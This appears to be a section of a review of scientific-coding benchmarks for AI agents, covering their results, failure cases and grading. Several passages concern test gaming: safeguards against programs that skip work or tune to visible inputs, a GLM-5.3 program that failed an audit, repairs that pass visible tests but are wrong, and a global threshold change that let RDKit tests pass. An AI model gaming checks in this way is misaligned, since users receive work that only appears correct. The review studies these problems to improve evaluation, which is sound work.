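A program can easily gain speed by skipping necessary work, so the benchmark has several safeguards. The agent can test its program on one set of inputs, but the grading software also uses hidden inputs of the same size with different starting data, so a program tuned to the visible case may fail. A program that fails any accuracy check or audit gets a speed of zero. The software does not time the preparation phase, so the rules allow a program only to reserve memory there. The software rebuilds each program from its source in a clean directory and ignores any prebuilt version the agent left. Claude Opus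 5 examines the logs and code for forbidden internet access, parallel agents and untimed computation.

The accuracy checks also catch some wrong answers that simpler checks would pass. If a particle 100 units from the origin should move by 0.01 in one step, a program that never moves it has an error of only 0.01% in its position. The software therefore compares how far particles moved, and by that measure the error is 100%. Tasks that end in a large system of equations require the returned answer to satisfy the system to a stated accuracy. The software checks this directly because rounding can make an iterative solver's running estimate of its accuracy too high.

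Sun and colleagues compared correct programs that round differently or add numbers in another order, then set the tolerances above those differences and well below the effect of mistakes such as a missing term or a reversed sign. In their tests, correct programs fell far inside the tolerances and faulty ones far outside, so moderately different tolerances would have given the same verdicts.

The table gives the results from September 2026, as percentages of the 50 tasks, with one attempt per task.

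| Model | Passed | Passed and over half the expert speed | Passed and over 90% of the expert speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 66 | 22 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 42 | 16 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 88 | 28 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 86 | 38 | 16 |
| GLM-5.3 | 86 | 34 | 16 |
| Qwen-3.8-Max | 52 | 34 | 14 |

GLM-5.3 also wrote one program that passed the accuracy checks but failed an audit.

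The programs came close to expert speed mainly on regular grids, where each point needs the same calculation on its neighbours. They were much slower at detecting collisions and solving large systems of equations. In one collision task, GPT-5.6 Sol's program reached 0.7% of expert speed.

Some programs were slow because of the numerical method they used. On a task to solve the Poisson equation with fixed values at the edges, Claude Opus 5 used a simple preconditioner, a transformation that helps an iterative solver converge, and reached 5% of the expert program's speed. GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash used multigrid, which removes errors on coarse and fine grids in turn, and reached 24–30%. On the visible inputs, the expert program was nine times as fast as AMGX, an established library for such problems, so the three multigrid programs were probably at least twice as fast as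 AMGX.

When Opus 5 had a 50% longer deadline, the share of its programs above 90% of the expert speed rose from 22% to 34%, and two programs beat the experts by more than 5%. GPT-5.6 Sol hardly improved.

These two models' perfect pass rates are hard to compare with Gemini 3.1 Pro's 54.1% on PDEAgent-Bench. The models on GPUPhysBench were newer, could test their programs for up to an hour, and did not have to choose the discretisation. Any of these differences could explain most of the gap.

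### How accurate is accurate enough

The table compares how the four benchmarks decide that a program is correct.

| Benchmark | Reference answer | Accuracy limit | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODE-1000 | Exact formula from SymPy | Relative error below 1% | None |
| PDEAgent-Bench | Exact formula for 536 problems, a very fine numerical solution for 109 | Ten times the baseline's error; the median limit is 0.23% | At most three times the baseline's running time |
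| CFDCodeBench (part of CFDLLMBench) | Exact formula or an expert's program | Relative error of about 32% | Error must shrink on a finer grid |
| GPUPhysBench | Usually the expert program's output | Set separately for each task | Audits; the score also measures speed |

The same program can pass one benchmark and fail another because their error limits differ. Gemini's program for the flow problem failed PDEAgent-Bench with an error of 0.099%, which is a tenth of what ODE-1000 allows and less than a three-hundredth of what CFDCodeBench allows. Scores of 54% on one benchmark and 14% on another therefore don't show which has harder problems, especially since the scores come from different models.

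A limit based on a baseline's error adapts to the difficulty of each problem, but it is loose where the baseline is inaccurate. For the 109 PDEAgent-Bench problems without an exact formula, the researchers kept a problem only if the baseline was within 5% of a much finer solution. Because the limit is ten times the baseline's error, it reaches 49% for the worst of these problems. The researchers describe such cases as rare and suggest capping the limit in a future version. They also tried limits from 2 to 100 times the baseline's error, which changed the pass rates but not the ranking of the top three models.

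The kind of reference answer determines what a benchmark rewards. If the reference is an exact formula, any method that gets close enough to the true solution passes. GPUPhysBench mostly compares a submission with a reference program that uses the same prescribed discretisation, so a submission that used a more accurate discretisation would give different numbers and could fail. This is a reasonable way to test whether an agent can carry out a specified method, but it doesn't test whether the agent would have chosen a good one.

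## Benchmarks built on scientific software projects and libraries

The solver benchmarks require a new program, but scientists write most of their code inside large packages that research groups have built over many years. A chemist who needs a new feature usually adds it to a package such as PySCF, where the code must work with thousands of existing lines and follow their conventions. AInsteinBench and SWE-bench Science test this kind of work by applying SWE-bench's method to scientific projects. PETSCAGENT-BENCH tests programs that call an established numerical library, and it grades both whether the answer is right and how well the program uses the library.

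### Bugs from six scientific packages

*AInsteinBench* (Duston, Xin and colleagues, 2025) contains 244 tasks from six packages: PySCF (quantum chemistry), Qiskit (quantum computing), OpenMM (the motion of molecules), RDKit (the structure of molecules), AMReX (grids for simulations such as fluid flow) and the Einstein Toolkit (black holes and other problems in relativity).

Many tasks come from merged pull requests that fix a scientific or numerical bug. As in SWE-bench, a test must fail on the old code and pass on the new. For the Einstein Toolkit, the researchers also made tasks by deleting a source file, which the agent has to write again from the documentation and the surrounding code. The grading software runs a simulation with the new file and compares the output with stored data, so the agent can write the file in any way that produces matching output.

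Two further steps address faults that OpenAI found in SWE-bench. A pull request often adds a function whose name does not appear in the issue, as in the `get_annotation` task. For such tasks, the researchers' software finds the new functions that the tests call and adds their names, inputs and outputs to the description. Experts with PhDs in the relevant fields then reviewed the tasks. They dropped tasks that were vague or involved no science, added tests where a wrong repair could pass, and removed tests that required one particular implementation.

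Claude Opus 4.5 solved the most tasks, 44.0%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with 42.8%. GPT-4o solved 7.0%. Opus and Gemini each solved 59.3% of the easy tasks, but Opus solved 30.2% of the hard ones and Gemini 17.0%. Scores also varied by package. Opus solved 67.6% of the Qiskit tasks but only 19.6% of the RDKit tasks, many of which depend on the three-dimensional shape of a molecule. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better.

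Each task has to run in a container on a few processors, so the benchmark leaves out repairs that need long simulations, many processors or heavy GPU code. It is therefore unlikely to include instabilities that appear only after a long run.

### Code that runs and breaks the physics

One Einstein Toolkit task is to write the file that sets up a wormhole, using a formula that the physicist Charles Misner published in 1960. At each grid point, the program computes a number ψ, which determines how much space is stretched there. It adds up one term for every whole number n from −N to N:

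1/|sinh(μn)| × 1/√(x² + y² + (z + coth(μn))²)

Here μ controls the wormhole's throat. At n = 0 the first factor is infinite and the second is zero, but their product approaches 1 as n approaches 0, so this term should be 1. The model left out both this term and the absolute value. Because sinh is negative for negative n, the terms for negative n then become negative. On the plane halfway between the wormhole's two mouths, where z = 0, they exactly cancel the terms for positive n and ψ is 0, although its true value is always above 1.

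The test caught the mistake because the largest value of one output was 2.26 instead of 80.18. Changing two lines fixed it. The mistake may come partly from the package's own documentation, which gives the formula without the absolute value.

In another task, from PySCF, the program must conserve the number of electrons. In one common method, each orbital holds up to two electrons, and a technique called smearing spreads the electrons over several orbitals to help the calculation converge. For a molecule with 15 electrons, or 7.5 pairs, the agent's code rounded the number of pairs to 8 and doubled it, giving 16 electrons. The calculation still converged, and most tests use molecules with an even number of electrons, where the rounding changes nothing. Checking the total number of electrons would catch the error immediately.

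A wrong convention can be harder to trace. A PySCF user reported that a calculation on diamond did not converge when it used the crystal's symmetry to reduce computation. The cause was a factor of e^(−ik·L) that should have been e^(+ik·L). The wrong sign gave a positive value for an energy that must be negative in an insulator like diamond. The agent wrongly concluded that the orbitals were out of order and added sorting code to a different file from the one containing the error.

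Agents also did good numerical work. One OpenMM task concerns a box of charged particles that repeats in all directions. The program splits the sum of the electric forces into two parts at a point set by a parameter α. The total energy should not depend on α, but for a single charged particle it differed by about 1.3 kJ/mol between α = 3 and α = 4. The agent identified and added the missing term, which cut the difference to about 0.001 kJ/mol. It then refined the grid and tightened the tolerances, which cut the difference to 0.00002 kJ/mol and showed that the remainder was numerical error, not another missing term. The agent knew from the task description that the energy should not depend on α, but it devised the test itself.

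### Three kinds of task in SWE-bench Science

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-bench Science*, took fewer tasks from many more projects: 119 tasks from 98 projects in 20 fields. The average task has about 80,600 lines of code. Its reference solution adds 118 lines and deletes 45, compared with 33 changed lines in SWE-bench. The tasks are of three kinds:

- In 52 issue-driven tasks, the agent repairs a known bug. The researchers reduce the original report to a symptom, such as two ways of computing a quantity that disagree, and remove any hint about the repair.
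- In 49 expert-exploratory tasks, the agent starts from a scientific problem, such as a biased measurement, and has to find the cause by running its own comparisons.
- In 18 engineering-integration tasks, the agent connects several modules so that a calculation works from input to final result.

The agent receives a description of the problem, the scientific definitions it needs, public tests it can run any number of times, and the project without its Git history. After the agent submits its patch, the grading software runs the hidden tests in a separate container. However, the paper's appendix names the original pull request for most tasks, so an agent with unrestricted internet access could look up the fix.

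Many of the tasks concern the meaning of scientific data rather than numerical methods. In one, a program must list a crystal's chemical elements in the right order in a file. Others test numerical skill. In one of these, a program that resamples images of the sky must conserve the total light even when the pixels are so small that rounding errors spoil the calculation of their overlap. Another concerns how random noise in a simulation should scale with grid cell size.

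Unit errors also appear, as in a chemistry program that splits the repulsion between electrons into short-range and long-range parts and uses each molecule's electron density to adjust the split. The program's grid is in bohr (1 bohr is 0.529 ångströms), but its density cutoff is not in matching units. Density is a number per unit of volume, so a cutoff meant for ångströms would be wrong by a factor of 1/0.529³, or about 6.7. The user would get a plausible number and no error message.

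### One crystal with two descriptions

In another task, a program stores the same crystal in two ways, and the agent must make the program compute the same energy from both. A simplified two-dimensional version shows how a repair can pass the visible tests and still be wrong.

Suppose the atoms sit on a square grid, one unit apart, and each atom's energy is the number of its nearest neighbours, which is 4. The program stores one atom and two steps that lead to its copies. The steps (1, 0) and (0, 1) describe the grid. So do (1, 0) and (2, 1), because one step of (2, 1) followed by two backward steps of (1, 0) leads to the atom directly above.

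The program checks only the copies it can reach with at most one step of each type, forwards or backwards. With steps (1, 0) and (0, 1), it finds all four neighbours. With (1, 0) and (2, 1), it finds only the left and right neighbours, so it calculates an energy of 2. An agent that sees this discrepancy might allow up to two steps of each type. Both descriptions then give 4, and a test comparing them passes.

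But (1, 0) and (3, 1) also describe the same grid, and reaching the atom above takes three backward steps, so the repaired program again returns 2. A proper repair would calculate how many steps are needed to cover a given distance. The real problem is harder because electric forces act at all distances and a program may also have to calculate the forces on the atoms and the stress in the crystal.

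SWE-bench Science's hidden tests are designed to catch such partial repairs. For exploratory tasks, they change, for example, parameter scales, coordinate order or boundary conditions. They also check for programs that return a stored answer.

### Public and hidden test scores

Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code had the best result. It solved 47.9% of the tasks (57 of 119), though on average it passed 96.6% of a task's public tests. The table gives percentages for six of the eight agents.

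| Agent's model | Public tests passed | Hidden tests passed | Tasks solved | Issue-driven solved | Exploratory solved | Integration solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.6 | 75.1 | 47.9 | 38.5 | 65.3 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100.0 | 73.2 | 42.0 | 26.9 | 57.1 | 44.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.3 | 75.6 | 40.3 | 34.6 | 46.9 | 38.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 98.3 | 66.3 | 35.3 | 25.0 | 44.9 | 38.9 |
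| GLM-5.2 | 94.1 | 63.6 | 31.9 | 17.3 | 46.9 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 96.6 | 51.8 | 14.3 | 5.8 | 24.5 | 11.1 |

The gap between 96.6% and 47.9% overstates how much harder the hidden tests are. The first figure is the average share of public tests passed, while the second is the share of tasks in which the agent passed every hidden test. On average, Opus 5 passed 75.1% of the hidden tests, so about 22 of the 49 points come from harder tests and 27 from the requirement to pass them all.

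The public tests still do not reliably show whether a repair is complete. Qwen3.5 had the same public score as Opus 5 but solved fewer than a third as many tasks, and DeepSeek V4 Pro passed every public test but failed 58% of the tasks. A scientist who asks an agent to repair her code usually has only tests that the agent can see, so she would have learned almost nothing about which of these agents to trust.

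All eight agents solved a larger share of the exploratory tasks than of the issue-driven ones, which is surprising because researchers designed the exploratory tasks to hide the cause. Real bugs may be harder than situations that researchers design.

### Four classes of failure

Xu and colleagues read the unsuccessful attempts and put each into one of four classes. Four attempts by Opus 5 did not run to completion and stayed outside the classes. The remaining 639 failures of the eight agents divide as follows:

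- In 211, the repair was incomplete or did not fit the rest of the software. An agent might correct the sign of a signal in the code that reads one file format and leave the other formats wrong.
- In 177, the agent had the wrong scientific idea. Brain atlases number the regions of the brain, and a program that averages neighbouring labels turns regions 3 and 7 into region 5, which is a different place.
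- In 153, the repair worked for the case the agent had seen but not for others, like the two-step search in the crystal.
- In 98, the agent fixed the visible symptom without finding its cause.

Opus 5 had 2 failures of this last type, while each of the other agents had between 12 and 15. Its most common cause of failure was a wrong scientific idea, which accounted for 24 failures. This suggests that it investigated more thoroughly than the others but often misunderstood the science.

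The classes are not sharply separated. A repair that covers one file format and misses another could count as incomplete or as a failure to generalise. The smaller DeepSeek model, V4 Flash, has 48 incomplete repairs and only 6 failures to generalise, while most of the other models have about 20 of each. This difference may reflect how the readers classified its attempts as much as the attempts themselves. Xu and colleagues do not report how often two readers agreed.

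### Removing the scientific guidance

If agents often misunderstand the science, explaining it should help. Xu and colleagues tested this on the 91 tasks where they could separate the scientific guidance from the other materials. They removed explanations of the principles, equations, expected properties, expert diagnoses and suggestions for the repair. The agent kept the code, the description of the symptom, the public tests and any definitions needed to understand the task.

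Without the guidance, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, while DeepSeek V4 Flash's fell from 23.1% to 16.5%. The average share of hidden tests passed changed by less than 1.5 percentage points for each model.

The researchers suggest that guidance can supply facts missing from the code, but can also lead an agent to settle too early on the explanation it has been given. They also suggest that weaker models benefit more. However, they did not test whether the differences could be due to chance.

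GPT-5.6 Sol solved 21 tasks under both conditions, 8 only with the guidance and 12 only without it. If the guidance made no difference, each of the 20 tasks solved under only one condition would be equally likely to be solved with the guidance or without it, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 8 would occur about half the time. DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 9 tasks only with the guidance and 3 only without it, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 15% of the time. Neither result is good evidence of an effect. The experiment does show that the guidance did not greatly improve GPT-5.6 Sol's results, even though it included experts' diagnoses.

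### Using a library as an expert would

An experienced colleague can have good reason to reject a program that returns the right answer. PETSc is a library of over 6,000 functions for solving equations on many processors at once. In 2022 its developers replaced `CHKERRQ`, the macro programs used to check for errors after each call, with `PetscCall`. Language models often write the old version. The program still compiles and gives the correct result, so it would get full marks on an ordinary benchmark.

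PETSCAGENT-BENCH, which *An Agentic Evaluation Framework for AI-Generated Scientific Code in PETSc* introduced in March 2026, also grades such choices. Its six problems include a stiff system of equations, fluid flow through porous material and the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. The descriptions leave out what an expert would work out alone, such as that the equations are stiff. Some PETSc tutorials solve similar problems, so the researchers changed the details. For example, the porous-flow tutorial uses finite differences, while the benchmark requires finite elements.

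Grading starts with four checks. The program must compile, run, show no memory errors and call PETSc correctly, and a program that fails any of these scores zero. Ten further evaluators then score it in five categories. The total is

35% correctness + 20% PETSc conventions + 15% speed + 15% readability and style + 15% choice of algorithm and solver

Ordinary software measures accuracy and speed. A program with a relative error ε scores e^(−ε/0.001) for accuracy, so an error of 0.1% earns 37% of the marks and an error of 1% earns almost none. Fixed rules check error handling and whether the code is suitable for several processors. A language model scores the other six qualities, such as whether the documentation is clear and the solver suits the problem, with reasons and a confidence for each. Within a category, scores with higher confidence count for more.

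Each model had three attempts per problem and could not compile or run its code. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 39.0 points out of 100, Gemini 2.5 Pro 38.9 and GPT-5.2 32.6. Of the 54 programs, 25 scored zero because they did not compile or crashed, and 13 scored above 80. None of the nine programs for the Navier–Stokes problem passed the first four checks, and five of them left some grid points out of the matrix they had to build. An agent that could read compiler errors would avoid some of these failures, and newer models would probably do better.

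Among the 29 programs that ran, the models did worst on PETSc conventions and correctness. Twenty of these programs scored only 0.30 for error handling, mostly because they did not use `PetscCall`. The researchers distinguish such outdated knowledge from poor numerical reasoning because access to current documentation might correct the first but not the second.

The total score hides this difference, because a program with entirely wrong numbers can still earn up to 65 points for speed, style and good use of the library. Gemini's program for the stiff system had clean code but asked the solver for too little accuracy. It scored 49, ten points above the best model's average, although a scientist could not use it. The benchmark also reports a score for each category, and these are more useful.

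### How far to trust the judge

The judge, GPT-5.2, was also one of the three models tested. The researchers argue that it did not favour itself much, because it came last. This is weak evidence, since 10 of its 18 programs scored zero at the compilation or running stage, where the judge has no influence.

In a second, more convincing experiment, the researchers saved the programs from one run and had Claude Opus 4.6 judge them too. For the 12 programs that passed the first four checks, the two judges' totals differed by 1.1 points on average. The judged qualities make up roughly a third of the total, so the judges differed by about 3 points out of 100 on those qualities. The largest difference, 4.5 points, was on one of GPT-5.2's own programs, which GPT-5.2 rated higher than Claude did. Running the same model again on the same problems changed the scores more than changing the judge did.

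The agreement shows that the scores do not depend much on which of the two judges gives them. Both could still be wrong in the same way, for example if both learned what good PETSc code looks like from the same old examples. The researchers call a comparison with independent PETSc experts an important next step. Until someone makes one, the judged scores are best used to compare programs scored by the same judge. The checks of error handling and accuracy do not have this problem.

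### Whether the hidden tests are fair

OpenAI found four types of fault in SWE-Bench Pro: overly strict tests, tests that check too little, descriptions that omit requirements, and misleading descriptions. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, explain why the usual method of selecting tests does not prevent these faults. It selects tests that fail on the old code and pass on the new, which shows only that they can distinguish those two versions. Such a test may check a single example of the intended behaviour, or depend on a detail of the original repair that other correct repairs may not share. In one study they cite, 45 of 177 correct patches were written differently from the developer's patch, and some changed a different part of the program.

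AInsteinBench, which builds on tests from pull requests, had some tests that were too strict and others that checked too little. One PySCF task was to make a calculation on an oxygen atom converge. The test allowed nine iterations, the number that suited the maintainers' repair. A model's repair reached the same energy to at least nine decimal places but failed because it took about 16 iterations. The bug report did not mention speed, and removing the limit fixed the test.

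An RDKit task had the opposite fault. RDKit builds three-dimensional models of molecules and should reject impossible shapes, but it was also rejecting some real molecules with small, strained rings. The maintainers relaxed the rule for those rings only. A model lowered the threshold from 0.50 to 0.20 for every molecule, which would let RDKit build molecules that cannot exist. The change still passed because the tests included only molecules that RDKit should accept.

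Duston and colleagues say their experts checked whether the tests accepted wrong repairs or rejected good ones, and revised the tests, but they do not report how many they changed. They describe the remaining tests as "imperfect scientific oracles", which may still have both faults.

SWE-bench Science reduces the risk of overly strict tests by using new hidden tests written for the benchmark. Each task's description is fixed before the writers of the tests and of the reference solution see each other's work, so details of one solution are less likely to end up in the tests. The benchmark also keeps alternative valid patches, which can show whether a test rejects correct solutions. The paper does not report how many tasks have such patches or how often a test turned out to be too strict.

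Omitted requirements are a greater risk, because the researchers deliberately reduce each description to a symptom and then run hidden tests on cases the agent has not seen. Whether this is fair depends on what the hidden test checks. An agent can work out from physics that a crystal's energy stays the same however a program describes the crystal, but it cannot work out a project's conventions that way. In one task, a program reads the output of a quantum chemistry package and must keep the right one of several tables showing how strongly a molecule absorbs light. A sensible repair can fail unless the description or the surrounding code shows which table to keep.

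The analysis of failures could not reveal such faults, because all four of its classes are types of agent error. If the tests rejected correct work in a quarter of the tasks, as in SWE-Bench Pro, about 89 fair tasks would remain, and the best agent's 57 successes would be 64% of them. Nobody has published an independent audit of SWE-bench Science, so the true share of tasks with faulty tests is unknown.

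Terminal-Bench-Science, a related benchmark released in August 2026, uses more extensive review. According to Terminal-Bench, scientists proposed 920 tasks from their own research, and 70 passed checks by specialists in the field, technical reviewers and a final reviewer. The best agent, again Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, solved 30.0% in three attempts per task. The reviewers also selected tasks that were difficult for the strongest models. This favours hard tasks but also broken ones, since models fail those too. The organisers plan to remove tasks that later reviews find underspecified.
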